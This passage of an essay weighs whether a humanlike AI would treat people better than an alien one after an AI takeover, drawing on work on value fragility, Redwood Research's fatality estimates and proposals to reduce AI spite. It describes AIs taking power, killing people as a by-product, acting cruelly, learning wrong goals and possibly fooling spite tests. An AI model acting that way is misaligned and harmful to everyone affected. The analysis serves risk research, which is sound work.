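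The puppet parable is also a warning about humanlike AIs, since its AI learned from human data and got human motives slightly wrong. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether learning from people makes an AI more likely to want what people want, and answer, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They compare relying on this to hoping that monkeys at typewriters will produce Shakespeare. Asking for only the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting the typing errors would improve the odds enormously, but they would still be hopeless. An AI that cared about something close to kindness or friendship would probably still not care about it in the way people need.

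Davidson disagrees, because he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and AIs will discover, so an AI will probably care about things we recognise. A critic on LessWrong pointed out that systems trained by reward often learn the wrong goal. For example, one system that was supposed to identify tumours learned to identify measuring rulers instead. Researchers could work out what that system had learned, but the critic expected this to become harder as systems grew more complex, though they admitted to having no strong evidence.

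The pattern OpenAI's researchers found in GPT-4o gives Davidson some support, because the misaligned model was using a recognisable human idea of villainy. But recognising a concept is easier than wanting the right things to the right degree, and nobody has seen how a superintelligent system would act if its version of friendship were slightly wrong.

### Whether other people's values would be just as bad

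If a small error in values ruins the future, other people's values might ruin it too. Carlsmith examines this problem in *An even deeper atheism*. Yudkowsky has long argued that value is "fragile", meaning that losing one ingredient can make the rest worthless. A superintelligence that wanted happiness but had no concept of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. One that didn't care about contact with reality might put everyone in a simulation.

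The usual explanation is that two goals can lead to the same actions in ordinary life but to different ones when somebody pursues either goal to the extreme. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Today both would build hospitals and ban torture. If they could rearrange the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with blissful minds, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty because nobody would suffer.

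Carlsmith points out that these are human philosophies. Some of his friends would be content with perfect experiences on repeat, or with a happy life in a simulation. By Yudkowsky's standard, these friends would destroy nearly everything of value if they had unlimited power. Selfish people have the same problem with one another, because each wants the universe for themselves. Carlsmith thinks nobody has defended the convenient assumption that people would all reach similar conclusions if they thought about their values for long enough.

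If we follow the reasoning far enough, each of us should trust nobody else with the future, not even our own future selves, because a book or a love affair might change our values slightly. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky believes this. Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would do far better with the universe than an AI that wanted only paperclips, because they wouldn't kill everyone and would make the future a good place to live. He takes the strange conclusion as a reason to look harder at the assumptions, particularly that one agent will push a single goal to its limit.

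Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would apply to any descendants who differ from us. Culture and natural selection will change what people want, and we can't predict the result, so by the same logic our great-grandchildren will want worthless things and kill anyone weaker. He also doubts that joy is rare among possible minds, that training gives no information about what an AI will want later, and that people's influence over AIs will end early.

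Yudkowsky and Soares often use ice cream to show how badly training predicts desires. Evolution favoured eating well, but people ended up craving something that never existed in nature. Falk Lieder, commenting on Hanson's piece, thought this was predictable because evolution gave people a rough detector for useful food, and something that triggered it more strongly than real food was always likely to turn up. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries this way. Both points seem right, and they suggest that a humanlike AI with new powers would want some things we could guess and others we couldn't.

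Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from the fragility of value is therefore weaker against humanlike AIs than it first seems. If tiny differences in values are fatal, human motives give us little reason to trust an AI, but also little reason to trust a human ruler. If people with quite different values could still create good futures, as Carlsmith thinks, then a much wider range of values is good enough, and an imperfect copy of human motives might fall within it, though the values of an AI that cares only about paperclips would not.

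Carlsmith adds that people have never relied on shared values alone. They live together peacefully partly because nobody has enough power to remake the world, so they seldom find out what their neighbours would do with that much power. On this view, an AI dictator is frightening largely because it is a dictator. But dividing power among many AIs would not protect people if none of the AIs cared about them.

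### How much concern people need to survive

A superintelligence would give up almost nothing by keeping humanity alive. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that working around people would delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a year, and probably less than a month. The AI would lose less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. An AI with no reason to spare people would probably kill them as a by-product of its expansion, for instance by boiling the oceans with waste heat. But an AI that valued human survival even a millionth as much as everything else would have reason to accept that loss.

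According to the notes, there is about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive. They might care slightly about people themselves, or hope to make a deal with someone else who does, such as an alien civilisation. A slight reason might not be enough if, for example, the AI is impatient or several AIs are racing one another, so the chance that AIs have such a reason and that it is enough is about 70%. An AI might also kill people to win or keep power, which a slight concern for them wouldn't prevent. The notes' overall guess is that a takeover by AIs acting against their developers' intentions would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction.

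These are rough guesses, and one reader gave very different ones. The reader saw about a 1% chance that training would leave an AI with useful concern for people, because developers who could manage that would probably have prevented the takeover. If something like concern survived, the reader expected the AI to satisfy it with crude simulated humans who praised its work all day, much like Soares's puppets.

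A humanlike AI should have a better chance than an alien one of caring at least slightly about real people. In the discussion of Davidson's essay, one commenter argued that nearly everything people want beyond food and safety involves other people, whether they want to be loved or feared, so a human ruler would want to keep some people around. Another commenter replied that a dictator could replace them with AIs that were funnier, friendlier and better-looking. Hitler had to look after his inner circle because he needed its help, but a ruler with superhuman machines would not need human help.

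A desire for company would protect people less under a humanlike AI than under a human dictator. A lonely human might still insist on human company, while an AI could find friends, rivals and admirers among other AIs. Its wish for an audience would protect people only if it wanted a human audience. Inheriting direct sympathy for people would be much safer, and as little as a millionth of the AI's total concern might be enough to keep them alive.

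### Deliberate cruelty

Keeping people alive would take few of a powerful AI's resources, but so would torturing them. An AI with a faint wish to see its enemies suffer could satisfy it without giving up anything else it wanted.

An alien AI would rarely want to make people suffer. It might do so as part of a threat against somebody who cared about them, which Redwood Research notes could be worse than death. It might also develop odd desires about people because people were so prominent in its training. But in its notes, Redwood Research gives only an 8% chance that an active wish to kill people, or to do something equivalent to them, would cause many deaths. Humans have far more motives for cruelty, including revenge, envy, sexual desire, religious hatred and the pleasure of being feared.

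Althaus and Baumann are mainly concerned with people who score high on the "dark tetrad", which adds sadism to the dark triad. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing prisoners and had their loved ones watch. Hitler ordered his men to film the slow hanging of the officers who had tried to kill him in 1944, and according to his minister Albert Speer, he watched the film repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann imagine such a man with an obedient superintelligence and no natural limit on his lifespan. Nobody would be left to restrain him, and his victims might not even be able to hope to outlive him.

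They caution that historians may notice signs of malevolence more readily in leaders who did great harm, and that political instability or extremist ideology may explain more of that harm than personality does. They also mention autocrats with apparently kinder characters, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Marcus Aurelius.

People who aren't sadists can also be cruel. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people on whether humans should create hell, if it doesn't already exist, to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14% of respondents agreed, also chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought at least 1% of humanity (more than 80 million people) deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the figure was 19 to 25%.

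Agreeing with a survey question is much easier than building a torture chamber, and many of these people would probably hesitate if they had to watch. But the survey still weakens the argument that human motives would make an AI safe, because they presumably thought they were standing up for justice. A humanlike AI could pick up the same belief from its training text as part of an otherwise sincere conscience, whereas an AI that wanted only paperclips would have no opinion on who deserved to suffer. Training the humanlike AI to care more about right and wrong might then make it crueller to people it considered wicked.

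The essay on fanaticism concludes that the worst futures may come from fanatics who misuse obedient AI, rather than from AIs that pursue their own aims. A perfectly obedient AI would carry out a fanatical ruler's orders. A humanlike AI with a decent character might refuse, but a humanlike AI that shared the ruler's hatreds would help him willingly.

Extinction and tyranny can therefore pull the comparison in opposite directions. Suppose that a takeover could have three results, with these invented chances:

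| | Extinction | Mild rule | Cruel rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien AI | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Humanlike AI | 20% | 75% | 5% |

If mild rule is worth 1, extinction 0 and cruel rule −K, the alien AI scores 0.39 − 0.01K and the humanlike AI scores 0.75 − 0.05K, so the humanlike AI is better if K is below 9. Someone who thinks permanent, deliberate cruelty is a hundred times as bad as mild rule is good should prefer the alien AI, even though it is three times as likely to kill everyone.

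Developers might be able to improve these odds by removing the motives for cruelty and keeping the rest. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite as wanting to frustrate other people's preferences for its own sake, and suggests that reducing it could help even if developers fail to make an AI share their goals. In the example, lowering the humanlike AI's chance of cruel rule from 5% to 1%, and raising its chance of mild rule by the same amount, would make that AI the better choice however bad cruelty is.

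That could be difficult, because some human punishment is useful. An AI that never retaliated might be unable to deter attacks on itself or the people it protects. But if developers reward it for retaliating, it may learn to enjoy revenge. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes looking for ways to train AIs to punish without teaching them to enjoy revenge, and developing tests for spite. Such tests may be easy to fool. Althaus and Baumann note that clever, malevolent people can lie on personality questionnaires, and that many dictators successfully presented themselves as selfless servants of the common good.
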